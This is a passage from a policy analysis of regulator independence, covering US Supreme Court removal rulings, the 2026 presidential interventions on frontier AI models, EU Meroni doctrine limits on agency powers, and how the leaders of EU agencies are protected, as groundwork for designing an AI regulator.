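The Court distinguished a commissioner from a postmaster by describing the postmaster as a "purely executive" officer and the FTC's work as mainly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". The FTC filled in the details of a broad ban on unfair competition, reported to Congress, advised courts on remedies and judged complaints against companies. On this view, the FTC used none of the President's executive power, so Congress could protect it from the President's control. The Court added that officials who can be removed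 at will "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence".

The Court gradually abandoned this reasoning. In cases from 1976 to 1986, it held that suing companies and making binding rules are executive tasks, even when an agency performs them. In 1988 it conceded that the powers the FTC had in 1935 would now count as executive, at least to some degree, but in the same case it upheld removal protection for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials.

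The Court then refused to extend the protection to new kinds of agency. In 2010 it ruled against a double layer of protection at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the audit regulator that Guha and colleagues suggest as a model for checking AI auditors. In 2020 it ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from removal. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested then that Congress could fix the problem by putting several members in charge of the bureau, but in 2026 he wrote the opinion that closed off this option.

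### The arguments in Trump v. Slaughter

Rebecca Slaughter was one of the two Democrats Trump dismissed from the FTC. He wrote that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not allege inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the dismissal and overrule *Humphrey's Executor*.

Roberts began with Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a single President and requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". He reasoned that no president can do this alone, so subordinates use the power on the President's behalf. If the President could not dismiss them, they could use it against the President's wishes, and voters would no longer know whom to blame. Roberts also relied on the First Congress. When it created the first departments in 1789, it wrote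 the laws on the assumption that the President already had the power to dismiss department heads.

On this reasoning, any agency that applies a law to private parties uses executive power. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies under about 80 laws, so its commissioners are the President's subordinates. Roberts also doubted that removal protection takes politics out of regulation, because an agency with less to fear from the President often becomes more obedient to Congress.

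Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that nothing in the Constitution's text gives the President an unlimited power to dismiss officials. During the debates over ratifying the Constitution, Alexander Hamilton said that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officials. In Sotomayor's reading, the First Congress settled whether the President could dismiss officials at all, but not whether a law could limit the reasons. More than a dozen presidents have since accepted commissions whose members are protected from removal. Sotomayor accepted that officials should answer to the President, but thought that stability and impartiality also matter, and that elected politicians should strike the balance.

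The majority is more convincing about the weakness of the 1935 ruling than about what should replace it. Even Slaughter did not claim that today's FTC uses no executive power. But one failed justification for removal protection does not prove that Congress can never limit dismissals, and the early history looks less clear than Roberts suggests.

Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but warned that Congress may have given these agencies such wide powers to make rules and judge cases only because it expected them to be independent. The President now controls those powers and can veto any bill to take them back, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities in both houses to override a veto.

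### What the Court left open

The Court decided only the FTC's case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes the protections at dozens of similar agencies as being on "precarious legal footing", but those protections remain in the statutes. The Court declined to define the limits of executive power and left open whether Congress can protect the judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, from removal.

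The biggest question the Court left open is whether the President may dismiss officials below the top of an agency at will. The law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks the ruling "opens the door" to the argument that he may. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the ruling could give the President direct control over virtually all federal employees.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

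In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Governors serve 14-year terms and the President may remove them only "for cause". Trump cited an allegation of mortgage fraud from before Cook joined the bank, which she denies. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided on the same day as the FTC ruling, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while the case continued. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

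The majority relied on history. In 1791 the First Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered to private shareholders. When Congress chartered a second bank in 1816, it let the President appoint only five of the 25 directors. The founders believed that even a suspicion of political manipulation could ruin confidence in the currency. The Court saw the Federal Reserve as the successor to these banks and concluded that Congress could protect its governors from removal too.

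The Court also held that a governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to respond. A social media post telling Cook to resign did not meet this requirement. The Court set a "substantial threshold" for cause, because otherwise any past misstep could become a pretext for dismissal. Governors would know this, and it would affect their decisions about "what to say and how to vote".

The same worry surely applies to a nuclear commissioner deciding whether a reactor is safe. The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently because of its history and did not show that central bankers need independence more than safety regulators do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who voted against Cook, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. The report suggests the Court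 may look for similar founding-era precedents when it judges other agencies.

An American AI commission would have no such predecessor. Congress probably could not solve the problem by giving the commission's work to the Federal Reserve, because the Court declined to extend its approval to new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

The exception may also be fragile. The Court made an interim decision by a single vote, and has not decided whether the allegations against Cook are sufficient cause to dismiss her. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* points out that presidents have other ways to pressure the bank.

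### The NRC and the FAA

In June 2025, three weeks after signing Executive Order 14300, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the NRC. Hanson was a Democrat and former chair of the commission, and his term ran until 2029. *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law, and Hanson said the President had given no cause. But Hanson did not challenge the dismissal in court, so no judge has ruled on whether it was legal.

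The NRC's protection allows removal on the same three grounds as the FTC's. The NRC also makes binding rules and penalises companies that break them, which the Court counts as executive work. The law firm DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) says the NRC's protection "may be vulnerable". The reasoning of the FTC ruling very likely applies to the NRC, though a court could still distinguish the two agencies.

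Removal protection was already failing in practice before the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. It works only if the dismissed official sues and a court quickly reinstates them. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep two members of other agencies out of office while their lawsuits continued, so Hanson would have had little chance of returning quickly to the NRC, even with a strong case under the law at the time.

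The head of the FAA never had this protection, only a five-year term. In the Cook case, the U.S. Supreme Court described the end date of such a term as "a ceiling" on an official's time in office, "not a floor". Michael Whitaker took over the FAA in October 2023 and resigned on the day Trump returned to office in January 2025, about 15 months into his term.

If the reasoning of the FTC ruling applies to the NRC, its commissioners are now about as easy to dismiss as the FAA's administrator. Unlike the FAA, however, the NRC is led by several people and is outside any government department. A president who wanted to change a decision might have to replace three people instead of one, and find successors the Senate would confirm.

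### The safeguards that remain

The Senate still has to confirm the heads of these agencies. It can reject a nominee who seems unqualified or too close to the industry, but it cannot stop the President from dismissing a good commissioner. It is also a weaker check when the President's party controls it.

Congress can require a quorum, a minimum number of members, before a commission may act. This gives the Senate some leverage, because it can refuse to confirm new members and leave the commission unable to decide. A president could also disable the commission by dismissing members until it falls below the quorum. Losing the quorum at a licensing regulator like the NRC would hold up new reactors. But it would help the companies overseen by a regulator without licensing power, like the EU's AI Office, because their models would stay on the market while nobody could order the companies to fix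 a problem.

A rule requiring more than a simple majority could force the President's appointees to win over at least one member of the other party. On a five-member commission split three to two, for example, a decision might need four votes. But if the President dismissed the two minority members and left their seats empty, the commission could not act under that rule. If the rule instead required two-thirds of the members in office, the remaining three could act without any vote from the other party. The Congressional Research Service warns that supermajority rules could make it hard for an agency to act quickly, or at all.

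Required procedures are probably the most dependable safeguard. American agencies must generally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain the final version, and companies or citizens can challenge it in court. A new chair therefore cannot rewrite the rules immediately. These procedures do much less to stop an agency from quietly dropping an investigation.

Expert staff can also resist pressure if they are hard to dismiss. An engineer with a secure job can put on record that a reactor design is unsafe, even if the commissioners approve it. But this protection is weakening too. Gorsuch's opinion in the FTC case cites a 2026 regulation that moves tens of thousands of additional posts into a category without the usual protection from dismissal. The President has also extended White House review of major draft rules to many independent agencies.

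### Presidential control of AI models in 2026

The United States has no independent agency for AI, so in 2026 the President and his staff dealt with the most capable models directly. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the order required national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily submit unreleased models. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing. The legal website Just Security points out that the President could not have imposed such licensing without authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress.

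Ten days later, the government used a different power, export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. The Commerce Department applied them to two Anthropic models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the government had forced Anthropic to take both models off the market. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

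OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* relays a Politico report that the company had not originally planned any restriction and consulted two White House offices about it. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

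The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, calls it voluntary "in name only". The Lawfare analysis also describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

One clear advantage of this approach is that the government could restrict a model within days, while a commission might have spent months writing a rule. But developers had no published standard to prepare for, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in individual companies "without clear rules". Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a restriction reflects a real danger or a company's standing with the President. An independent commission could also show favouritism, but its members could refuse a request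 from the White House, and it could be required to publish its reasons.

### What the rulings mean for a European agency

The Court based its decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on Article II of the US Constitution. The decision does not bind the EU, whose treaties do not place all executive power in one elected person. EU legislators already restrict the dismissal of some agency heads, such as ESMA's chair.

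But in the United States, a statutory protection from removal lasts only as long as judges consider it constitutional. A unanimous Supreme Court upheld the FTC's protection in 1935, and Congress built dozens of agencies on that basis. The protection ended after 91 years, although the relevant part of the Constitution had not changed. The powers of EU agencies also depend partly on how judges read the treaties, because the Meroni doctrine is a court-made rule.

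European legislators could prepare for a similar reversal. For example, if a court struck down the protection from removal of an AI agency's leaders, the agency's most far-reaching powers could lapse after a set period unless legislators renewed those powers. This would avoid the problem Gorsuch described, in which powers meant for an independent body pass permanently to politicians. But a successful lawsuit by an AI company could then weaken enforcement, so basic powers such as testing models should continue in any case.

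They could also make removal protection easier to enforce by requiring written charges and a hearing before any dismissal, and by letting the official stay in post until a court had reviewed it. Cook remained at the Federal Reserve because judges blocked her dismissal while the case continued. Slaughter was out of office for most of her lawsuit, while the FTC operated with commissioners only from the President's party.

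## What EU law allows an agency to decide, and how its leaders are protected

American judges have limited how far Congress may protect a regulator's leaders, while the EU's Court of Justice has been more concerned with how much a regulator may decide. EU legislators are fairly free to protect an agency's leaders from dismissal. But if they give the agency too much discretion, a company it fines can ask the Court to annul the decision and set aside the legal power behind it.

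### The Meroni ruling and the short-selling case

The limit on agencies' discretion comes from a 1958 Court ruling in a dispute over scrap metal. Imported scrap cost European steelmakers more than local scrap, so the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, charged all users of scrap a levy to subsidise the imports. It let two private-law bodies run the scheme. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill, and the Court ruled in its favour.

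The Court held that the High Authority could delegate "clearly defined executive powers", because judges could check their use against criteria set in advance. It could not delegate wide discretion that amounted to making economic policy, because another body's choices would then replace the High Authority's. The treaties divide power among particular institutions, and the Court treated that division as a guarantee for the companies affected. Simoncini (2025) notes in *Eroding Meroni* that the Court rejected the delegation even though the High Authority had an observer with a veto in the bodies that ran the scheme.

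In the 1981 *Romano* case, the Court added that an administrative commission could not adopt "acts having the force of law". Read strictly, the two rulings would have confined agencies to advice and routine administration. One way legislators have avoided this limit is to let an agency draft technical rules that the Commission then adopts. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1620*, which created AMLA, requires the agency's draft standards to be technical and free of "strategic decisions or policy choices". The Commission may amend or reject a draft only after coordinating with AMLA.

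Agencies also publish guidelines that nobody is legally bound to follow. A national supervisor that departs from AMLA's guidelines must give its reasons, and AMLA makes the departure public. Simoncini argues that such pressure can make guidelines necessary to follow in practice, and cites EASA's technical specifications for aircraft, which manufacturers treat as binding. An AI agency could set testing standards in the same way.

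In 2014 the Court allowed an agency to issue binding orders of its own. Short sellers sell shares they do not own, hoping to buy them more cheaply later. After the financial crisis, the EU let ESMA restrict or ban the practice in an emergency, and the United Kingdom challenged this power. The Court's adviser in the case, the Advocate General, saw a need to weigh the benefits of independent agencies against the danger that they might become "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power", as European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) reported. The Court upheld ESMA's power. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) lists the conditions that persuaded it:

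- ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or financial stability that crossed borders.
- National authorities must have failed to deal with the threat.
- ESMA had to consult the EU's financial risk board and avoid doing disproportionate harm to the markets.
- It had to review each measure at least every three months.

These conditions still left ESMA a lot of room for judgement, since experts often disagree about whether a market is in danger. The Court accepted this because the law set limits that judges could enforce and the work required professional expertise. It also set *Romano* aside, because the modern treaties expressly allow agencies to adopt general rules, and the treaties let companies challenge those rules in court.

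### The Single Resolution Board rulings

The next important case concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that decides what to do with large failing banks. On 6 June 2017 the European Central Bank announced that Spain's Banco Popular was failing or likely to fail. The next day the SRB adopted a plan to sell it to Banco Santander for one euro, and the Commission approved the plan less than an hour later. Shareholders and creditors who had lost their money sued the SRB. A lower EU court let the case go ahead because it considered that the SRB's plan had legal effects of its own.

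The Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that decision in June 2024. It held that the plan was not binding until the Commission endorsed it, so the Commission had to answer for it in court. Such a plan has to balance financial stability, national budgets and the interests of shareholders, and the Court found these policy choices "inextricably linked" to the technical ones. The Commission had endorsed the plan in less than an hour, but that did not matter, because by law it could have objected and forced the SRB to change the plan.

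The ruling looked like a partial return to Meroni. Simoncini, writing in October 2025, saw two conflicting models. In the ESMA case, the agency could decide alone because the law limited its discretion. The law also limited the SRB's discretion, yet the SRB could not decide without the Commission.

Two months later, the Court moved back towards the ESMA model. ABLV, a Latvian bank, had lost access to dollar payments in 2018 after the US Treasury proposed to designate it a money-laundering concern. The SRB decided that the public interest did not require a rescue plan, and ABLV argued that the SRB had no power to make that decision. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest* (2026), the Court rejected this argument because, to refuse a plan, the SRB only had to find that the legal conditions for one were missing. It did not have to choose between rescue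 tools, spend money or impose any measure. The Court added that its 2024 findings "relate only to the case of resolution schemes". The SRB's chair welcomed the confirmation that the SRB could take such decisions without other institutions' endorsement.

An agency can make a binding decision alone if legislators have already made the main policy choices, the law sets criteria for the decision, and judges can check whether the agency followed them. If a decision involves trading off conflicting public goals and has serious consequences, the Commission or the Council must be able to change it and must take responsibility for it. Many decisions fall between these two cases, and nobody can be sure how the Court would treat them.

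### What existing agencies decide

Legislators have given EU agencies very different powers. The EMA only advises the Commission on medicines, but the Commission nearly always follows its opinion, so the EMA has more influence than its formal powers suggest.

EASA issues certificates itself and can order airlines and manufacturers to act on a safety problem. In March 2019 it suspended Boeing 737 MAX flights in Europe by its own decision. ESMA can fine a credit rating agency or withdraw its registration, which ends its business in the EU. The law on rating agencies lists the possible infringements and sets a range of fines for each, depending on the company's turnover. It also specifies how much to add or subtract for factors such as repetition or cooperation, so ESMA has limited discretion over the amount.

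AMLA will have some of the strongest powers of any EU agency. It will choose 40 financial groups to supervise directly, using criteria such as how risky they are and how many countries they operate in, and will be able to give them binding orders and fine them. AMLA's creation shows that legislators and their lawyers consider these powers lawful under the Meroni doctrine, but no company has been able to test them in court because AMLA has not yet begun direct supervision. Bruegel therefore goes a little too far in treating AMLA's creation as confirmation that the doctrine permits such powers, as do Zenner and Koomen.

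### The AI Office's tasks under the Meroni test

An agency could, with little legal risk, take over the task of demanding information from providers. The law already defines which documents a provider must keep, so the agency would only have to decide what else it needed to judge compliance, as ESMA does with rating agencies.

Evaluating an AI model takes specialist judgement, since evaluators must choose which attacks to try and how long to keep trying. But the ESMA ruling allows discretion based on professional expertise, and a test by itself requires the company only to provide access. Bruegel classes both information requests and testing as technical powers.

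**Designating a model as posing systemic risk.** Checking whether a model's training exceeded the compute threshold is mostly arithmetic. Designating a model below the threshold takes more judgement, but the AI Act lists criteria for it, including the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The Act's scientific panel, whose members the Commission selects, also advises on classification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Robust governance for the AI Act*.

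Bruegel considers designation one of the Commission's most discretionary powers, and Zenner and Koomen would leave it with the Commission. But AMLA can choose the companies it supervises, which suggests that the law may not require this. An agency could probably apply the existing criteria to individual models. It could not change the threshold, because that would amend the law for every developer, and the treaties reserve that kind of delegated power for the Commission.

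Bruegel thinks an agency could impose fines if well-defined criteria limited its discretion. The AI Act's current rule may be too loose to meet that condition. It sets a maximum fine and requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, but the Commission can choose any amount up to the maximum. Legislators could solve this by copying ESMA's schedule of fines.

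**Restricting a model.** The short-selling case is the closest precedent, because ESMA's emergency power also lets it stop companies from doing something otherwise legal. An agency could probably suspend a dangerous model for a limited period if the law required evidence of a serious risk, allowed suspension only as a last resort and required frequent reviews. A permanent withdrawal would be harder to defend, because thousands of companies might depend on the model and their losses would have to be weighed against the danger. The 2024 SRB ruling suggests that the Commission might have to endorse such a decision.

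The law could therefore let the agency suspend a model for three months and require the Commission's approval for a longer suspension. The agency could then act quickly in an emergency, but a foreign government would still have reason to lobby the Commission before the three months ended. Meroni shows that a veto might not satisfy the Court, so the Commission would probably also need the power to change the terms of the agency's decision.

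The ABLV ruling also suggests that an agency's decision to take no action is easier to defend than an order to withdraw a model. This is awkward for supporters of strong enforcement, because an agency could close a case alone but would have to wait for politicians to approve its toughest orders.

The Commission can also end a case by accepting a company's promises. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to competition law, where companies can avoid a formal finding of infringement by offering to change their behaviour. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can make such promises binding if they address a systemic risk. An agency would find it hard to use this power within clear limits, because the terms are negotiated. To accept an offer, it would also have to decide whether the promised safeguards were good enough, which is the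 hardest question in the Act.

### Judging whether safeguards are sufficient

Suppose a model refuses to help design a dangerous virus, but a skilled attacker can get past its safeguards in about ten hours. Measuring the ten hours is technical work, but deciding whether ten hours is enough means weighing the danger against the model's value to the researchers and companies that use it. If the agency demanded stronger safeguards, the model might also refuse legitimate questions from biologists. The Court meant this sort of balancing when it described broad discretion as reconciling objectives that are "sometimes contradictory".

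Commentators disagree about who may make this judgement. Bruegel counts it among the discretionary powers because it is complex and partly subjective. Yet Bruegel also argues that enforcement of the AI Act would be legally easier to hand to an agency than enforcement of the DMA, on the assumption that the Act leaves little discretion. That assumption holds for documentation duties but not for judging safeguards, which is a large part of supervising frontier models.

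Zenner and Koomen are more confident. They describe everything after designation as "downstream technical enforcement" and see no obstacle in Meroni as long as the agency's powers are technically defined and courts can review them. But they call proposals for genuinely independent authorities "constitutionally fragile" without a change to the treaties. They think their own plan avoids this problem because the Commission keeps the policy decisions. Whether the plan does depends largely on whether judging safeguards counts as a policy decision.

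Simoncini would drop the distinction between technical and political powers because complex technical assessments often involve value judgements. She thinks the Court should accept an agency's discretion wherever legislators have already set the priorities. That would help an AI agency considerably, but it is only a proposal, and the 2024 ruling still tied discretion to policy choices that an agency cannot make alone.

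The safest solution is probably to divide the decisions between the Commission and the agency. For the DSA, Bruegel suggests that the Commission have the last word on broad principles, while the agency defines the detailed measurements and audit standards. For AI, the Commission could decide what level of attack a model must withstand, and the agency could decide how to test this and whether a particular model had passed. Judges could then compare the agency's decision with the published standard.

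Nobody yet knows how to write many of these standards. Until they exist, the agency's first decisions would show the whole industry what counts as sufficient. Bruegel warns that decisions that set precedents can come to resemble rulemaking, which Meroni forbids. The agency's legal position would therefore be weakest in its early years, when it had few standards to rely on. This strengthens the case for letting the Commission settle the main standards before it hands over enforcement.

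### Who appoints and dismisses the heads of agencies

EU legislators have protected agency heads in different ways. The heads of the older technical agencies, EASA and the EMA, have weaker protection than those of the financial agencies.

| Body and its head | Who appoints the head | Who can dismiss the head, and why | Who votes on the main board | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, executive director | Management board, from a Commission list | Management board, by two-thirds and on a Commission proposal; no grounds listed | Member states and the Commission | Fees and EU budget |
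| EMA, executive director | Management board, on a Commission proposal | Management board, on a Commission proposal; no grounds listed | Member states, Commission, Parliament, and patients', doctors' and vets' groups | Mostly fees |
| ESMA, chair | Council, after Parliament's confirmation | Council, on a Commission proposal and with Parliament's approval; serious misconduct or no longer meeting the conditions of the job | Heads of national supervisors | National supervisors, EU budget and fees |
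| AMLA, chair | Council, on a Commission proposal and with Parliament's approval | Council; same grounds as ESMA | Chair and five full-time members | Fees and EU budget |
| AI Office, director | Commission | Commission can reassign or retire the director without alleging misconduct | No board of its own | Commission's budget |

The directors of EASA and the EMA have no removal protection in the strict sense, because their agencies' founding laws do not limit the grounds for dismissal. However, the board can dismiss them only if the Commission proposes it, so they are protected as long as the two disagree. If national governments and the Commission both wanted a lenient aviation regulator, they could replace EASA's director for refusing to cooperate.

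ESMA's chair has stronger protection. Since a 2019 reform, the Council has chosen the chair from a shortlist drawn up by ESMA's Board of Supervisors, which consists of the heads of national regulators. Bruegel's description of the board as appointing the chair does not reflect this change. The Council can dismiss the chair only on limited grounds, and both the Commission and Parliament must be involved. But the board still makes ESMA's most important decisions, including fines, so the chair can lose a vote to officials who may want to protect their own countries' companies.

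AMLA's design deals with that problem. Its executive board, which decides on individual companies, consists of the chair and five other full-time members. A separate general board of national supervisors deals mainly with rules and guidelines. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) of 22 May 2025* (2025), the Commission draws up a shortlist for the five other posts, the general board proposes candidates from it, Parliament approves them and the Council appoints them for four years.

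The Commission sent Parliament a shortlist for AMLA's first chair in October 2024 and proposed Bruna Szego two months later, according to the Council of the European Union. Parliament had to approve her before the Council could appoint her. AMLA's executive board then hired Nicolas Vasse as executive director in July 2025, according to the agency's announcement. He manages the staff and budget, and neither the Commission nor national governments chose him directly.

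AMLA's founding law (European Union, 2024) lets the Council dismiss the chair for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the requirements of the job. The Council can act on its own initiative, but it then needs a qualified majority of at least 20 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Parliament can propose a dismissal but cannot block one. The same rule applies to the other full-time members. AMLA's leaders are therefore better protected from the Commission than ESMA's chair is, but less protected from national governments acting together.

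The EU already has a stronger model in the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Politicians can ask for the Supervisor's dismissal, but only the Court of Justice can decide whether there are grounds and order it. At AMLA, the Council would decide whether the chair had committed serious misconduct, and the chair could contest a dismissal only by suing afterwards. Such a lawsuit does not automatically suspend the dismissal.

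Renewable terms also weaken a leader's independence. AMLA's chair can serve a second term only if the Commission proposes it, so a chair who hopes to stay has a reason to avoid annoying the Commission in the third and fourth years. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve a single eight-year term, which removes this incentive. An AI agency's leaders could likewise serve a single term of six or seven years, but legislators would then be stuck with a poor choice for longer.

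Control over an agency's funding is another way to influence it without dismissing anyone. Fees make an agency less dependent on the EU budget but can make it dependent on the companies that pay them. Even an agency with plenty of income may be unable to hire the experts it needs, because Parliament and the Council approve its list of permanent and temporary posts in the annual budget. A law creating an AI agency could set a minimum number of posts for testing models.

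### The head of the AI Office

The AI Office's director has considerable job security as an official but little protection against being removed from the post. The Commission cannot simply dismiss a permanent official, but it can transfer one in the interests of the service. The EU's staff rules also let it retire senior managers early on the same ground, without treating this as a punishment. The Commission could therefore move a director who pushed for an inconvenient investigation to another department on the same salary.

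The director's political superior, a commissioner, is no better protected. Under the EU treaties, commissioners must resign if the Commission's president asks. A president who wanted to drop a case against an AI company could therefore replace a responsible commissioner who refused. There is no evidence that this has happened in AI enforcement, and a sudden resignation would attract attention. But officials can usually guess what their superiors want and may act on it without being asked, a danger the Court of Justice has taken seriously in cases about national regulators.

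### The Court's rulings on national regulators

András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor in 2008 for a six-year term. The Hungarian government replaced his office with a new authority and ended his term at the end of 2011, almost three years early, arguing that it was free to reorganise its institutions. The Commission sued, and the Court ruled against Hungary in April 2014 in *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12).

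The Court held that Hungary could create a new authority but had to let Jóri finish his term unless he met the legal grounds for dismissal, because EU law required data protection supervisors to act with "complete independence". Hungary could, for example, have put him in charge of the new authority until 2014. The Court reasoned that if governments could end a term whenever they reorganised an office, supervisors might begin to obey them in advance, which it called "prior compliance".

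Under this reasoning, a government cannot get around a ban on dismissal by abolishing a regulator's post. The Court applied a similar principle in 2016, after Spain merged its telecoms regulator with others and dismissed two of its leaders before their terms had ended. But this protection can be slow. In the Hungarian case, the judgment came more than two years after Jóri lost his job and did not reinstate him.

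In 2021, the Court ruled against Germany in *Commission v Germany* (C-718/18). German law let the federal government set rules for how the national energy regulator calculated the charges for using electricity and gas networks, although EU directives gave that task to the regulator. The Court held that the regulator had to be free of instructions from politicians as well as companies, even if the instructions took the form of general rules. Germany objected that this would give unelected officials too much power. The Court answered that democracy allows public authorities outside the ordinary government hierarchy, since parliament can still define their tasks and courts can review their decisions.

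This ruling is in tension with the Meroni doctrine, which Germany also tried to rely on. The Court requires a national energy regulator to make some economically important choices without the government's guidance, while an EU agency may need the Commission to guide or approve similar choices. The formal explanation is that Meroni protects the balance between EU institutions, which a national regulator does not upset. Even so, an official at Germany's regulator in Bonn can have more freedom from politicians than one at an EU agency.

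### Why no equivalent duty binds the Commission

The rulings on national regulators all apply specific EU laws that require independence. The AI Act has some rules of this kind for member states. For certain high-risk uses, such as border management and justice, national governments must appoint a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2026). These supervisors must therefore meet strict standards of independence that do not apply to the AI Office, which supervises the most capable AI models.

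The EU treaty requires the Commission to be "completely independent" and forbids its members to take instructions from any government, so Zenner and Koomen slightly overstate when they write that no equivalent duty applies at EU level. A commissioner who dropped a case because the US government ordered it would breach the treaty. But the treaty also makes the Commission responsible for trade and for proposing laws. When commissioners decide by themselves that a fine would endanger a trade deal, they are weighing one of their own tasks against another, and nobody has instructed them.

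The difference dates from when the EU opened up markets such as energy and telecoms. National governments often owned the largest companies, so legislators wanted regulators that those governments could not control. They saw the Commission as neutral, which was easier to believe when it was less involved in industrial policy and security, and when fewer of its cases concerned companies backed by a powerful foreign government.

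Legislators could amend the AI Act to give the AI Office some independence without moving it out of the Commission. They could, for example, set a fixed term for its director and forbid commissioners to instruct it on individual cases. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, is a partial precedent. It is part of the Commission, but a 2015 law bars its director-general from taking instructions on how to produce statistics. Under the current Act, however, the College of Commissioners would still have to approve fines, so these changes would protect investigations more than their outcomes.

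### How easily legislators could undo the protections

An AI agency's protections would normally be part of an ordinary EU regulation. Weakening them would require the Commission to propose an amendment, and a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council to agree. This would protect the agency better than an American regulator whose leaders the president can dismiss. But no single government could veto the amendment, and the Digital Omnibus took only about seven months from proposal to adoption. Legislators can also change several founding laws at once. According to *MARLA* (2026), a paper on regulatory learning under the AI Act, the Omnibus amended EASA's founding regulation as well as the AI Act.

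The Hungarian ruling might not protect an EU agency's leaders if EU legislators abolished or merged their agency. The ruling applied an EU law that Hungary had to follow, but EU legislators can change their own laws. Data protection authorities have stronger legal protection because the treaties and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights both require independent supervision of personal data. The treaties also protect the European Central Bank, and all 27 member states would have to agree to weaken that protection. Neither the treaties nor the Charter provides similar protection for an AI regulator.

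The Commission's exclusive right to propose EU laws can both protect an agency and expose it to pressure. Governments and members of Parliament who dislike an agency cannot amend its founding law unless the Commission proposes the change. But the Commission would have lost powers to the agency and might want them back. It could also influence the agency just by threatening to propose a reform.

Legislators could make this harder by writing into the founding law that changes to the rules on leadership take effect only after the current leaders' terms end. In practice, they did roughly this at ESMA, where the chair in office during the 2019 reform stayed until his second term ended in 2021. A later Parliament and Council could repeal such a clause, but they would have to do so openly. The clause would also remove one motive for reorganising the agency, because legislators could no longer use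 a reform to remove a particular leader in the middle of a case.

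## Whether independence produces better enforcement

Protecting an agency's leaders from removal is worthwhile only if independent regulators enforce the law better than others do. Supporters of a European agency assume this, as does Mariniello, although he would leave the AI Act with the Commission for now. In his 2026 brief for Bruegel, he concedes that empirical evidence is limited but predicts that an independent authority "would greatly improve the quality of enforcement" of the EU's digital rules.

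### The argument from credible commitment

The main theoretical argument for independence comes from monetary policy. A government promises low inflation, but before an election it is tempted to boost employment by letting prices rise faster. Companies and unions expect this, so they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in 1977. The usual remedy is a central bank whose leaders do not face elections and care more about inflation than politicians do.

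Koop and Hanretty (2018), in *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, apply the same reasoning to regulators. A price cap on electricity can protect customers from a monopoly, but a government can also lower the cap to win votes. Investors who expect that will not build power stations. They have less reason to fear such a cut if an independent regulator sets the cap.

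An AI regulator could have the same problem. Suppose the EU announces that it will suspend any model that fails a test of its safeguards against biological weapons. If the first model to fail is one that thousands of European companies use, politicians will want to make an exception. A developer that expects the exception has less reason to pay for better safeguards. Officials are more likely to go through with the suspension if politicians cannot dismiss them for it, and if developers believe this, the officials may seldom have to suspend a model.

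Koop and Hanretty also describe the argument that an independent agency may be freer than a ministry to hire consultants and short-term specialists, so it can base its decisions on better information. Other researchers object that officials will master a subject only if they care about the policy and expect to keep their jobs. Koop and Hanretty think this objection matters less for regulators, because private companies also pay well for regulatory expertise. That demand would also make it hard for an AI agency to keep its best people.

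### Bruegel's trade-threat game

Mariniello uses a simple game to apply the commitment argument to American pressure. The EU chooses whether to enforce its digital rules against American companies, and the US chooses whether to impose tariffs. Suppose the EU gains 10 and the US loses 6 from enforcement, while the EU loses 15 and the US loses 5 from a trade war.

| | US imposes tariffs | US does not impose tariffs |
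|---|---|---|
| **EU enforces** | EU −5, US −11 | EU 10, US −6 |
| **EU does not enforce** | EU −15, US −5 | EU 0, US 0 |

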